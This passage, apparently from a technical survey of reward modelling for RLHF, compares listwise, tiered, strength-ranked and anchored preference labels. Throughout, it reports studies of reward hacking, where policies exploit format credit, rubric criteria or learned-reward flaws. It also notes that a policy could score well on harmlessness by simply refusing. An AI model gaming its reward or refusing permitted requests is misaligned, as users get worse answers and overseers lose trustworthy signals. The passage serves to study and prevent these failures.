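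The researchers started a new list after every 100 comparisons, so 500 comparisons produced five lists. These lists implied about 5,700 pairs, compared with 500 from independent comparisons. The simulator supplied the labels. The policies then learned from a fixed collection of earlier attempts (offline reinforcement learning). Across eight tasks, the average success rate was 40% with independent pairs, 75% with LiRE and 86% with the true reward.

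LiRE also changes the preference formula. It sets the probability that A beats B to r(A) / (r(A) + r(B)), with positive rewards, whereas Bradley-Terry uses e^r in place of r. Choi and colleagues tested the two changes separately on four of the tasks. The figures are average success rates in per cent.

| Formula | Independent pairs | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 30 | 40 |
| LiRE | 49 | 73 |

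The new formula accounts for much of the improvement. But with longer reward model training, lists also raised average success across the eight tasks from 57% to 75% under the Bradley-Terry formula.

The control tasks have a known true reward, so it was possible to check whether lists made the learned rewards more accurate. On a box-closing task, lists raised the correlation between learned and true rewards from 0.76 to 0.85 with the Bradley-Terry formula, and from 0.74 to 0.96 with LiRE's. Independent sampling usually compares a segment only once, which leaves its distance from most others unknown. In a list, a segment that beats 40 others must be well above one that beats five.

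Fitting the lists directly again had no advantage over splitting them into pairs. With 1,000 comparisons, splitting gave an average success rate of 83%, compared with 70% for a listwise loss. However, this loss was a softmax over scores assigned by rank rather than the full Plackett-Luce likelihood.

In a small test with human labels, one of the researchers made 200 comparisons for each method. With the Bradley-Terry formula, the success rate was 38% for independent pairs and 78% for lists. However, annotators cannot easily share the work on a list, because each answer determines the next comparison.

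### Ranking comparisons by strength

*ResponseRank* lists comparisons in order of the apparent strength of each preference. Suppose an annotator takes 5 seconds to choose the full explanation of winter (A) over the false one (D), and 20 seconds to choose A over the correct single sentence (B). The faster choice suggests a stronger preference, so the method puts the A-D comparison first, the A-B comparison second, and an anchor with a score of 0 last. It fits this order with the Plackett-Luce likelihood, using the reward gap in each comparison as its score.

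If the reward gaps are 2 for the fast choice and 1 for the slow one, the loss is 0.72. If the gaps are swapped, the loss is 1.53. The Bradley-Terry loss would be 0.44 in both cases, because it depends on the gaps but not on which preference was stronger. With a single comparison in the list, the two methods are identical.

Some annotators work faster than others, and long texts take longer to read. The method therefore ranks comparisons only within groups, such as those made by one annotator on texts of similar length. It uses only the order of the times, so it doesn't require a rule for converting seconds into preference strength.

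The team tested the method on four control tasks: a running cheetah, a swimmer, a two-legged walker and a car on a highway that must make room for merging traffic. For each task they trained a reward model on 4,000 pairs of movement segments, then froze it and trained five policies against it with PPO. The true reward determined both the preferences and their strengths, so the experiment shows how much nearly ideal information about strength can help. Each table cell gives the plain Bradley-Terry result first and the ResponseRank result second. Accuracy is in per cent, and the returns are the total true reward at the end of training and at its peak.

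| Task | Accuracy | Final return | Peak return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 99.5 / 99.8 | 5,084 / 5,345 | 5,307 / 5,624 |
| Swimmer | 94.8 / 97.9 | 21 / 168 | 44 / 176 |
| Walker | 99.6 / 100.0 | 2,532 / 2,364 | 2,961 / 3,742 |
| Highway | 84.5 / 84.3 | 11.6 / 12.1 | 12.1 / 12.4 |

The team repeated the experiment with three levels of noise in the rewards used for labelling. ResponseRank had the higher final return in 12 of the 16 combinations of task and noise level. Most differences in accuracy were within the confidence intervals, and the returns varied widely between runs. On the swimmer task, for example, the 95% confidence interval for ResponseRank's final return was 168 ± 202.

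The evidence is most consistent on the highway task, where ResponseRank's final return was 0.5 to 1.2 higher at every noise level. The accuracies never differed by more than one percentage point, so the benefit presumably came from the sizes of the reward gaps, which accuracy doesn't measure.

On the walker task, policies trained with ResponseRank reached a higher peak true return than those trained with the plain loss, but then fell by 1,378 points, compared with 430 for the plain loss. Either reward hacking or unstable training would produce this pattern. Distinguishing them would require checking whether the learned reward kept rising while the true return fell.

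### Response times and annotator agreement on language data

The same paper also applied ResponseRank to MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of written responses. Four annotators judged each pair and said whether their preference was slight or clear, and the dataset records how long they took. The reward models, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, were trained on one randomly chosen judgment per pair. The table gives average scores on RewardBench 2 over 30 runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

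| Source of the strength ranking | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (plain Bradley-Terry loss) | 52.6 ± 1.0 |
| Random order | 47.7 ± 1.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 ± 2.0 |
| Stated strength (slight or clear) | 53.2 ± 1.2 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 ± 0.9 |

Ranking by response time worked no better than ranking at random. The recorded time included rating each response on several criteria and writing justifications, so it was a poor measure of how hard the choice had been. For the typical annotator, response time had a correlation of −0.08 with agreement and 0.47 with text length. On artificial data in which response times did reflect preference strength, *ResponseRank* matched the plain loss with 61 to 83% of the comparisons.

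Stated strength gave a gain of 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Agreement gave a clear gain of 3 points and matched the plain loss with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement takes four annotators per pair, while the plain loss used only one verdict, so the method reduces the number of pairs but not the annotation work. It did use the extra votes better than the Bradley-Terry loss with agreement as soft labels, which gave a gain of only 0.5 points that was not statistically significant.

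The random-order control scored 72.2% on held-out MultiPref pairs, above the plain loss at 70.9%, but it was 5 points worse on RewardBench 2. Plain training scored 74.2% on the held-out pairs with two passes over the data instead of three, which suggests that the third pass caused overfitting. The ranking loss probably limits overfitting even when the order is meaningless. In the example with gaps of 2 and 1, it widens the smaller gap with a gradient of 0.02, compared with 0.27 under the plain loss. Anyone who looked only at held-out accuracy could wrongly credit the improvement to information about preference strength.

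Longer rankings helped when the signal was clean but were more sensitive to noise. With half the agreement values shuffled, full-length rankings did worse than the plain loss, while rankings of two comparisons were less affected. The team did not train a language policy against any of these reward models.

### Asking which preference is stronger

Annotators can also compare the strength of two preferences directly. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, show a labeller two comparisons and ask which has the clearer winner. The loss is

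loss = −log σ(gap of the stronger preference − gap of the weaker preference).

This is the Llama 2 margin loss, except that it replaces the hand-chosen margin with the model's current gap on another comparison, one with a weaker preference. The method holds that gap fixed during the update because the model could otherwise reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

They tested the idea only on language models, using DPO rather than a separate reward model. In the main experiment, they derived preference strength from differences between the scores that language models had given to responses in UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They paired preferences either at random or by matching each one with two weaker ones. The table shows, in per cent, accuracy on held-out comparisons and the policy's win rate against ordinary DPO, as judged by a larger reward model.

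| Training of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2 | – |
| Score difference as margin | 71.9 | 61.3 |
| Loss scaled by score difference | 72.1 | 53.7 |
| Preferences compared at random | 71.1 | 62.4 |
| Each preference compared with two weaker ones | 80.0 | 57.8 |

The most accurate model did not produce the best policy. Chittepu and colleagues then flipped half the strength labels at random, which removed all information from them. The model trained with two weaker preferences became slightly more accurate, but its win rate fell. Its 9-point lead in accuracy therefore came mainly from how the method sampled the comparisons, which gave weak preferences more weight. The labels helped improve the policy, but this did not show up in the model's accuracy.

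In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1 judged which preferences were stronger, using 5,000 comparisons from the dataset. The resulting policy beat ordinary DPO 62.2% of the time, compared with 56.9% for a policy trained with margins based on the scores. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the two policies reached 11.1% and 10.4% after correction for length, within each other's margins of error. AlpacaEval is the more independent test, because the judge that produced the 62.2% figure was trained on the same dataset as the policies.

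### From control tasks to language models

Even with a known true reward, a successful policy doesn't prove that the learned reward was good. Choi and colleagues point out that on some popular offline benchmarks, policies do well even when the reward is random, always zero or reversed. Offline algorithms avoid actions missing from the data, so if the data contain mostly good behaviour, the policy tends to copy it whatever the reward. Choi and colleagues therefore collected new datasets. Results from language models trained with a strong KL penalty could be similarly misleading, because a policy that stays close to a good starting model can write good answers despite a poor reward model.

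The benefit of long lists may not carry over to language tasks. All the segments in a control task serve one goal, so any two can be compared and a single list can hold dozens. Responses to different prompts usually can't be compared, so a list as long as LiRE's would need dozens of responses to the same prompt. Rankings of preference strength avoid this difficulty because an annotator can judge whether a preference on one prompt is clearer than a preference on another.

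Control tasks also give a policy fewer shortcuts to exploit. In the LiRE and ResponseRank experiments, nearly all the labels came from the true reward, sometimes with random noise. Random errors tend to cancel out as data grows, but a shared bias, such as a preference for long answers, remains, and a policy can exploit it. The vision-language model in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* could have had such a bias. Its instructions for the door task were to judge the door's angle and ignore the gripper's position.

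Finally, the robot arm policies started without skills, and their main difficulty was learning the task. A language policy already writes competent answers when reinforcement learning begins, and the concern is that it will later get worse. A label that speeds up early learning may not help prevent that decline. The robot arm's reward model also received new judgments in every round, which could correct a policy that had begun to exploit it. ResponseRank's control experiments kept the reward model fixed, so they more closely match language model training with a fixed reward model.

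## Ordered quality tiers in Seed1.5-VL and RecGPT-V2

An annotator who sorts responses into tiers judges each one against a standard and doesn't have to order responses of similar quality. ByteDance used tiers to train the reward model for Seed1.5-VL, a model released in May 2025 that answers questions about images and video. The shopping app Taobao used them in RecGPT-V2, a recommendation system it described in December 2025. Neither company compared tiers with ordinary binary pairs, so it is unclear whether the tiers made their reward models harder to exploit. A 2026 method instead uses tier labels to fix the scale of the rewards, and its developers tested it with reinforcement learning.

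### Tiers from problems with known answers

*Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes two sources of tiers. The first was human annotators, who compared several responses to each prompt and rated them on a five-point scale. To save time, ByteDance gave them a suggested ranking from its latest reward model before they began, which the report says made their judgments more consistent. This could also bias them towards the model's ranking, since an annotator who is unsure may accept the suggested order, and the next reward model would then learn the old one's mistakes.

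The second source needed no human judgments. The team collected prompts with known answers and added a format requirement, such as marking the result with "Final Answer:". Models wrote several responses to each prompt, and existing vision-language models checked them for correctness and format. This gave three tiers, from best to worst:

1. correct and well formatted
2. incorrect but well formatted
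3. incorrect and badly formatted

A model generated all of these responses normally. The team avoided inserting errors into good responses because reward models tend to learn to detect traces of the editing.

ByteDance's reward model compares two responses at a time, so a tiered list must be split into pairs for training. If eight responses fall into tiers of three, three and two, they give 21 pairs with a clear winner. The other seven pairs lie within a tier and have no label.

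The tiers leave out correct answers in the wrong format. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for correctness and 5 points for format. The three tiers then score 6, 5 and 0, so the model orders every training pair correctly. But it would give 1 point to a correct answer without the "Final Answer:" marker and 5 points to a wrong answer with it. The tiers would not correct this, because they never compare a correct answer in the wrong format with a wrong answer in the right format. The human ratings might, if annotators saw enough such cases.

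### From comparisons to a reward

The reward model is itself a vision-language model that reads a prompt and two responses and outputs a short verdict on which is better. The probability of that verdict measures the strength of the preference. Such models often favour a response because of its position, so the team runs every comparison in both orders. Seed1.5-VL reports that this reward model was more robust than a Bradley-Terry one, but gives no figures and no comparison with a version trained without the tiers.

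*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) gives the details and compares both kinds of reward model, trained on 261,760 human comparisons. The generative model was more accurate on responses like those in training (69.5% against 65.8%) and on new kinds of prompt (74.4% against 70.9%). The two were about equal on RewardBench. The labels were binary, so the result supports the design of the reward model but doesn't test the tiers.

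Reinforcement learning needs a reward for one response, and this model only compares two. ByteDance therefore gives it a reference answer y\* for each prompt, either the known answer or the best of several responses from the model before reinforcement learning. The reward for a new response y is its estimated chance of beating the reference:

reward(y) = ½ × [P("yes" to "is y better than y\*?") + P("no" to "is y\* better than y?")].

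A response identical to the reference gets 0.5, and no response can get more than 1. Xu and colleagues argue that this ceiling limits reward hacking. In Bradley-Terry terms, widening the lead over the reference from 0 to 2 raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.88, while widening it from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02. A policy that already beats the reference by a wide margin therefore gains little by exaggerating features that the reward model scores highly. The ceiling doesn't protect against a trick that turns a losing response into a winning one, because the reward rises steeply when the response and the reference have similar scores.

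With a 70-billion-parameter policy, their method scored 52.3 on ByteDance's internal tests, against 50.9 for standard PPO, and beat it on six of eight public benchmarks. They attribute the gains in reasoning to less reward hacking. They report only final scores and don't include a gold reward that would show when either policy began to decline.

The choice of reference also mattered. In tests on a smaller model, the overall score was 39.2 when the reference was a single random response, 41.7 when it was the best of 30, and 41.2 when it was the best of 50. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to using an ordinary reward model to pick these references, because its highest scores become unreliable as the number of candidates grows. But the drop is only half a point and could be due to chance.

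### The tier loss in RecGPT-V2

RecGPT-V2 predicts what a Taobao user may want, as short tags such as "Wool Blend Cardigan", and writes a line of text to accompany each recommended product. *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how a group of AI evaluators sorts these outputs into tiers. Each evaluator checks one quality, such as relevance or factual accuracy. A further model, the Senior Reviewer, then combines their verdicts:

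- **Bad (B):** the output fails on at least one quality.
- **Superior (S):** it has no such failure and does well on enough of the qualities to pass a set threshold.
- **Average (A):** it has no such failure but misses the threshold.

RecGPT-V2 trained its evaluators on labels from human annotators and on Bad examples made automatically by pairing outputs with the wrong users. The trained evaluation system agreed with people on whether an output was Superior for 82% of tags and 70% of explanations, so its tier labels for explanations contain many errors.

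The team then turned the evaluator into a reward model f that gives each output a score between 0 and 1. Every Superior output counts as a positive example against all Average and Bad ones, and every Average output counts as a positive example against all Bad ones:

loss = −sum over each Superior or Average output y of log( e^f(y) / (e^f(y) + sum over outputs y′ in lower tiers of e^f(y′)) ).

Take the four answers about winter, and suppose A (the full explanation) is Superior, B and C (the two short, correct ones) are Average, and D (the false one) is Bad. The reward model scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. The loss has three terms:

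| Positive example | Compared with | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C and D | 1.07 |
| B | D | 0.51 |
| C | D | 0.55 |

The loss has no term that compares B with C, but it still affects the gap between them because it pushes C's score up by 0.20 and B's by only 0.15. It tends to even out the scores of responses in the same tier.

Limiting the scores to between 0 and 1 also caps the gap between any two of them at 1. With one Superior and one Bad output, the loss therefore cannot fall below 0.31, the Bradley-Terry loss at that gap.

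Taobao's test of this loss is unusually direct because it measured policies after reinforcement learning. It compared the tier loss with pointwise training, in which the reward model learns from each output separately. The tier loss raised the hit rate, which measures how well the predicted tags match the kinds of product users interacted with, from 31.24% to 32.60%, a relative gain of 4.4%. It also raised the share of explanations that people rated as high quality from 37.64% to 40.73%, a relative gain of 8.2%. The hit rate is the stronger evidence because it depends on what shoppers did.

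However, the baseline was pointwise, so any loss that compares outputs might have produced the same gains, including a Bradley-Terry loss on pairs from different tiers. The report gives no error bars for the comparison. Taobao also ran a two-week trial on live traffic, in which page views for individual products rose by 3.6%, but the trial compared all of RecGPT-V2 with its predecessor, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

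### Tiers and full rankings

Sorting nine responses into three equal tiers orders 27 of the 36 pairs. The nine unordered pairs are often the least reliable ones, such as near-duplicates and pairs of poor answers.

The Plackett-Luce model can be fitted to tiers, but the exact calculation takes a lot of computation. Because the order within a tier is unknown, the probability of the observed tiers is the sum of the probabilities of every ranking that agrees with them. In the winter example there are two such rankings, A-B-C-D and A-C-B-D. With ten responses in the middle tier there would be more than 3.6 million. Ma, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference*, found a numerical method whose running time grows with the cube of the size of the largest tier that needs ordering, instead of its factorial. RecGPT-V2's loss is easy to compute because it leaves other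 members of the same tier out of each comparison, but it no longer corresponds to the probability of the tiers under a Plackett-Luce model.

Tiers also make it possible to compare responses to different prompts, which rankings do not. A Superior answer about winter is better than a Bad answer about tax, provided the reviewer applies the same standard to both. RecGPT-V2 does not use this, because it only compares outputs for the same user and context, so a score of 0.8 for one user may not mean the same as 0.8 for another.

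*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses one rating scale for all prompts. Its reward model assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. Training concentrates the probability on 7 to 9 for responses labelled good, 4 to 6 for normal ones and 1 to 3 for bad ones. Across four model sizes, adding these labels changed the average score on four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 points. A common scale would add little to these scores, because the benchmarks mostly test whether a reward model can order responses to the same prompt.

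The main weakness of tiers is that they hide differences within a tier. As a policy improves, more of its outputs reach the top tier, where the labels don't distinguish between them. Tiers also exaggerate differences at a boundary, because the loss separates responses just above and just below it however similar they are.

### What a policy may learn first from a format tier

Seed1.5-VL's middle tier gives credit for good format even when the answer is wrong. Suppose that during training the reward model scores the three tiers 2, 1 and 0, and the reference answer is correct and well formatted. A wrong, badly formatted response then has a 12% chance of beating the reference. Fixing the format raises this to 27%, and fixing the answer as well raises it to 50%. Format therefore accounts for about two fifths of the possible gain. It is also much easier to learn, because the same formatting works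 on every prompt, while each problem needs its own solution.

A policy would therefore probably learn the format first. That is harmless if it then learns correctness, because once every response is well formatted, format no longer affects which one scores higher. But Shang and colleagues showed that partial credit can leave a policy stuck on the easier of two constraints. The risk is greater if the reward model overweights format, which the missing fourth combination makes possible.

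RecGPT-V2 provides evidence of a similar problem. Its developers first added several rewards together, including one for accurate tags and one for diverse tags. Later in training, easier goals such as diversity dominated and accuracy fell. The final hit rate was 27.4%, below the 29.2% the model had reached with supervised training alone. When they instead gave the main reward only to outputs that passed a threshold on the secondary goals, the hit rate rose to 32.6%. This 5.2-point difference is almost four times the difference between the tier loss and pointwise training.

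A format tier should make correct format a condition for earning any reward, not a source of partial credit. ByteDance does this for one rule, giving zero reward to a response that fails to separate its reasoning from its solution. The Senior Reviewer's rule for Bad outputs is similar, but it puts an output with one defect in the same tier as an output with four. Fixing three of the four defects therefore earns nothing unless the reward model has learned to distinguish between such outputs itself.

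### Anchors that fix the reward scale

Tier labels can also help a reward model to represent disagreement. If half of all annotators prefer A to B, both responses may be acceptable to everyone, or A may be one that half of them love and half dislike. A Bradley-Terry model gives A and B equal rewards in both cases. A Gaussian reward model gives each response two numbers, an average reward r and a spread s that reflects how much people differ about it. The chance that A beats B is

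P(A beats B) = Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve from 0 to 1 much like the sigmoid.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons alone cannot determine these numbers. Suppose responses A and B have average rewards of 1 and 0, each with a spread of 1. A then wins 76% of the time. A also wins 76% of the time if the average rewards are 10 and 0 and both spreads are 10. The votes fit both cases equally well, no matter how many annotators vote. Because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, the scale could even differ from one prompt to the next.

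Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two anchors, a low and a high quality threshold. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels for whether it exceeds each threshold, which amounts to sorting it into a bad, normal or good tier. Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of people who would place the response above the low threshold τ₁ and the high threshold τ₂, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which Φ equals those shares. Then

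s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and 84% of people place a response above the lower threshold and 16% place it above the upper one. The response's average reward is then 0 and its spread is 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the average is still 0 but the spread is 2, because more people place the response below the lower threshold or above the upper one.

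The training loss is the error on the comparisons plus 0.1 times the error on these tier labels. For the comparisons, Fang and colleagues used the share of annotators who preferred each response. Their datasets had no tier labels, so they scored every response with either the existing reward model Skywork or one of two DeepSeek language models, and set the tier thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores.

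The table shows RewardBench results for reward models with 8 billion parameters. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. A model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

| Training | MultiPref: accuracy (%) | MultiPref: Brier | HelpSteer2: accuracy (%) | HelpSteer2: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority vote | 69.0 | 0.244 | 85.1 | 0.141 |
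| Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 72.6 | 0.203 | 87.1 | 0.130 |
| Gaussian, no anchors | 78.3 | 0.178 | 88.2 | 0.119 |
| Gaussian, Skywork anchors | 82.9 | 0.151 | 88.0 | 0.129 |
| Gaussian, DeepSeek-V4-Pro anchors | 80.7 | 0.164 | 88.8 | 0.117 |
| Gaussian, DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors | 83.1 | 0.158 | 87.6 | 0.132 |

Anchors improved accuracy and calibration on MultiPref. On HelpSteer2, two of the three anchored models did slightly worse than the Gaussian model without anchors.

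In their policy tests, Fang and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter policy, a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model, and 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref. In best-of-N sampling with N up to 64, the anchored models got the highest gold scores and the three unanchored ones were about equal. In PPO, the gold score soon fell with two of the three unanchored models, the Gaussian model and the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes, which Fang and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. The gold score stayed high throughout with the anchored models.

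Best-of-N had not shown this difference, and the majority-vote model had the higher RewardBench accuracy, at 75.9% compared with 71.7% for the Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares. Yet Fang and colleagues name only the majority-vote model as degrading quickly. Keeping the annotators' disagreement in the labels may therefore protect a policy to some extent, even without anchors.

Subtracting a multiple of the learned spread from the average reward led to better choices in best-of-N sampling, which supports Zhu and colleagues' case for pessimism.

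It is less clear whether the anchors worked for the reason the theory gives. In the theory, each tier label reflects the reaction of a randomly chosen person, but in the experiments a single model scored each response, so the labels carried no information about how much people disagree. The learned spread may partly measure how hard that model's score is to predict.

The anchors also let the reward model learn from Skywork's judgments, which none of the baselines had access to. Skywork alone scores 93.1% on RewardBench, well above every model in the table. Fang and colleagues did not include an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the same comparisons and tier labels, so their results do not show how much of the improvement came from the extra labels and how much from modelling the spread.

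## Comparisons among the best responses

Tier labels do not rank the responses within the top tier. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a reward model most needs to be accurate among the best responses, because optimisation moves the policy towards them. Their theory and their experiments with written scoring criteria support this. However, a reward model trained only on pairs of excellent responses did worse than one trained on ordinary pairs, so it is not best to collect only comparisons between top responses.

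### Why mistakes near the top cost more

With β as the weight of the KL penalty, the policy that maximises the penalised reward gives each response y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model. With β = 0.1, a response that scores 0.9 gains 55 times as much probability, relative to where it began, as one that scores 0.5. Under strong optimisation (a small β), the policy writes almost nothing except the highest-scoring responses. The order of the low-scoring ones then hardly matters.

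Zhang and colleagues turn this into a theorem with two assumptions. The first is that the true rewards of the starting model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a response's true reward equals the share of those responses that it beats. The second is that the learned reward depends only on the true reward and has the same even spread, so the reward model can reorder quality levels but do nothing else. Let q(u) be the true reward of responses with learned score u. The KL divergence then depends only on β, whatever mistakes the reward model makes, and the policy's average true reward is

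∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)).

A mistake at score u therefore has weight e^(u/β). The table applies the formula to reward models that reverse the order in one part of the range. The figures are percentage win rates against the starting model.

| β | KL divergence | No mistakes | Worst half reversed | Best tenth reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 66 | 63 | 66 | 60 |
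| 0.2 | 0.65 | 81 | 79 | 80 | 63 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 90 | 90 | 89 | 60 |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 98 | 98 | 92 | 52 |

When the order of the best half of responses is reversed, the win rate rises and then falls towards 50% as optimisation increases, much like the gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured. Reversing the worst half lowers the win rate by a few points at first but has no effect under strong optimisation. Reversing only the best tenth has a limited effect, because the policy still ends up near the 90th percentile.

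The policy depends on which responses the reward model ranks highest, and these can include bad ones. Suppose a reward model ranks the worst 5% of responses above the rest and makes no other mistake. It still orders about 90% of random pairs correctly, but at β = 0.02 the policy's win rate is 11%. Comparisons among excellent responses would not reveal this mistake.

The second assumption also rules out most shortcuts. The theorem requires two equally good answers to get the same score, but a reward model that favours length scores the longer one higher. The theorem describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach. Shang and colleagues prove that a poor response with a middling score can slow training if the policy writes it often enough, so for a weak policy, mistakes lower in the range matter too.

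### Rubrics refined on good and great responses

Zhang and colleagues tested their argument with rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric for each prompt, then read two responses and revised the rubric to tell them apart. The "good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In some versions, GPT-4.1 revised the rubric repeatedly, each time using the two responses that scored highest under the current rubric. The most varied version drew its responses from 16 models.

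In one medical case, two great responses both diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye and scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric added a criterion for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, along with other changes. The responses then scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 8 billion parameters, against each set of rubrics. They measured accuracy in the high-reward region on pairs of responses from Qwen3-8B, a finished assistant, and in the low-reward region on pairs from the base model before this training. GPT-4.1 supplied the correct answers and judged the trained policies against Qwen3-8B. HealthBench is a separate medical benchmark.

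| Rubric | High-region accuracy (%) | Low-region accuracy (%) | Win rate, general prompts (%) | Win rate, medical prompts (%) | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3 | 66.2 | 31.3 | 21.7 | 0.300 |
| One good pair | 42.2 | 67.9 | 33.5 | 22.4 | 0.291 |
| One great pair | 45.8 | 66.7 | 36.8 | 26.5 | 0.316 |
| Four great pairs | 49.2 | 68.9 | 38.7 | 31.4 | 0.335 |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 47.9 | 69.8 | 39.7 | 34.4 | 0.351 |

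One great pair helped more than one good pair in the high region but less in the low region. The low-region difference is only 1.2 points on 1,000 prompts, which could be chance. The high-region accuracies are below 50% because the team counted ties as errors, so some of the improvement may come from breaking ties rather than correcting wrong orderings.

In longer runs on medical prompts, the training reward rose by similar amounts with every rubric. With the initial rubrics or those refined on a single pair, the win rate peaked early and fell sharply after about 60 steps. With the repeatedly refined, diverse rubrics, the decline began only after about 160 steps, so better rubrics delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it.

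The fairest test of the theory compares one good pair with one great pair, because the four-pair versions also had more revisions and the team did not try four good pairs. Even in this comparison, great pairs may help by supplying knowledge as well as by showing fine distinctions, since a stronger model's answers contain more correct medical facts, which GPT-4.1 can copy into the rubric. The rubrics with the highest accuracy in the high region also did not produce the best policy.

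Rubrics that can distinguish between great responses can still reward the wrong things. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions using a checker that agreed with stronger models on 92% of criteria. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained policy, but judges without them preferred the starting model. The policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. Many of the criteria checked whether an answer mentioned something, and adding more of these would not penalise false claims elsewhere in the answer.

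### From rubrics to reward models trained on comparisons

The theorem applies to any reward, including one learned from comparisons, but the remedy is harder to apply to learned rewards. Zhang and colleagues also trained Bradley-Terry reward models on pairs of medical responses, with GPT-4.1 choosing the better one in each pair, and then trained a policy against each reward model.

| Pairs used to train the reward model | Win rate (%) | HealthBench |
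|---|---|---|
| From the starting policy | 26.8 | 0.304 |
| From Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4 | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7 | 0.303 |

Training the reward model only on pairs of great responses produced the worst policy. Adding these pairs to ordinary ones raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned superficial features that appeal to a language model judge. A reward model trained on Gemini's prose may misjudge the policy's prose, whereas a criterion such as "mentions urgent imaging" applies to any answer. The result may also be specific to a small dataset. Each source supplied about 5,000 pairs, and training passed over them ten times, which increases the risk of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues note that other teams have succeeded with up to 20 million comparisons.

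Excellent responses written by the policy itself avoid the difference in style. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, reports that reward models became less reliable at high scores, which the researchers attributed to a lack of data in that range. They therefore had crowdworkers compare responses from their latest policies and retrained the reward model on the results.

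To check that the benefit did not come from having more data, they compared two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One contained only responses from early models. The other contained equal parts of early-model responses, responses chosen by best-of-N sampling, and responses from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. This is good evidence for collecting comparisons among better responses, because the reward models learned from human choices and people judged the policies. But the new responses were also more like those the reward model would score during reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of their quality from the effect of this similarity.

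For Anthropic's harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of two responses, so the data covered the most harmful responses well but the least harmful ones poorly. A policy could score highly just by refusing to answer. The researchers wanted it to explain why a request was harmful, but the comparisons contained little guidance on how to do that.

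### What best-of-N pairs teach a reward model

Developers can also find a policy's better responses by best-of-N sampling. They mark the best response as chosen and pair it with either the worst response or a random one from the rest. *West-of-N* (2024) added best-versus-worst pairs to human comparisons, which improved reward models about as much as adding more human data would have.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what Bradley-Terry training learns from constructed pairs. If the chosen and rejected responses come from separate draws, the learned reward is

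r(y) = log( probability of drawing y as chosen / probability of drawing y as rejected ),

plus a constant for each prompt. In a second paper, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, apply this to best-of-N pairs.

Suppose the policy writes three of the answers about winter a third of the time each: A (the full explanation), B (the correct single sentence) and D (the false answer). With N = 4, D is the best of the four only if all four are D, which has a probability of 1/81. B is the best if at least one is B and none is A, which has a probability of 15/81. A is the best in the remaining 65/81 of cases. If the rejected response is a separate random draw, the reward gap between A and B is log(65/15) = 1.47.

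| N | A chosen | B chosen | D chosen | Gap A–B | Gap B–D | Pairs comparing A and B | Pairs comparing B and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 33% | 11% | 0.51 | 1.10 | 44% | 22% |
| 4 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 1.47 | 2.71 | 49% | 10% |
| 8 | 96% | 4% | 0.02% | 3.21 | 5.54 | 50% | 2% |

The order is always correct, and the gaps grow with N. If F(y) is the share of the policy's responses that are no better than y, the gap between two responses grows by about log(F(better)/F(worse)) with every extra sample. Wider gaps make the order easier to learn, because it takes a larger estimation error to reverse it. But coverage shrinks, with comparisons between B and D falling from 22% of the data to 2% because B is rarely the best of eight.

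If the rejected response is the worst of another N draws, the gaps are even wider. At N = 8, about 93% of pairs compare A with D and only 4% compare A with B. The reward model's training data then contains many comparisons between excellent and false answers but very few between excellent and adequate ones.

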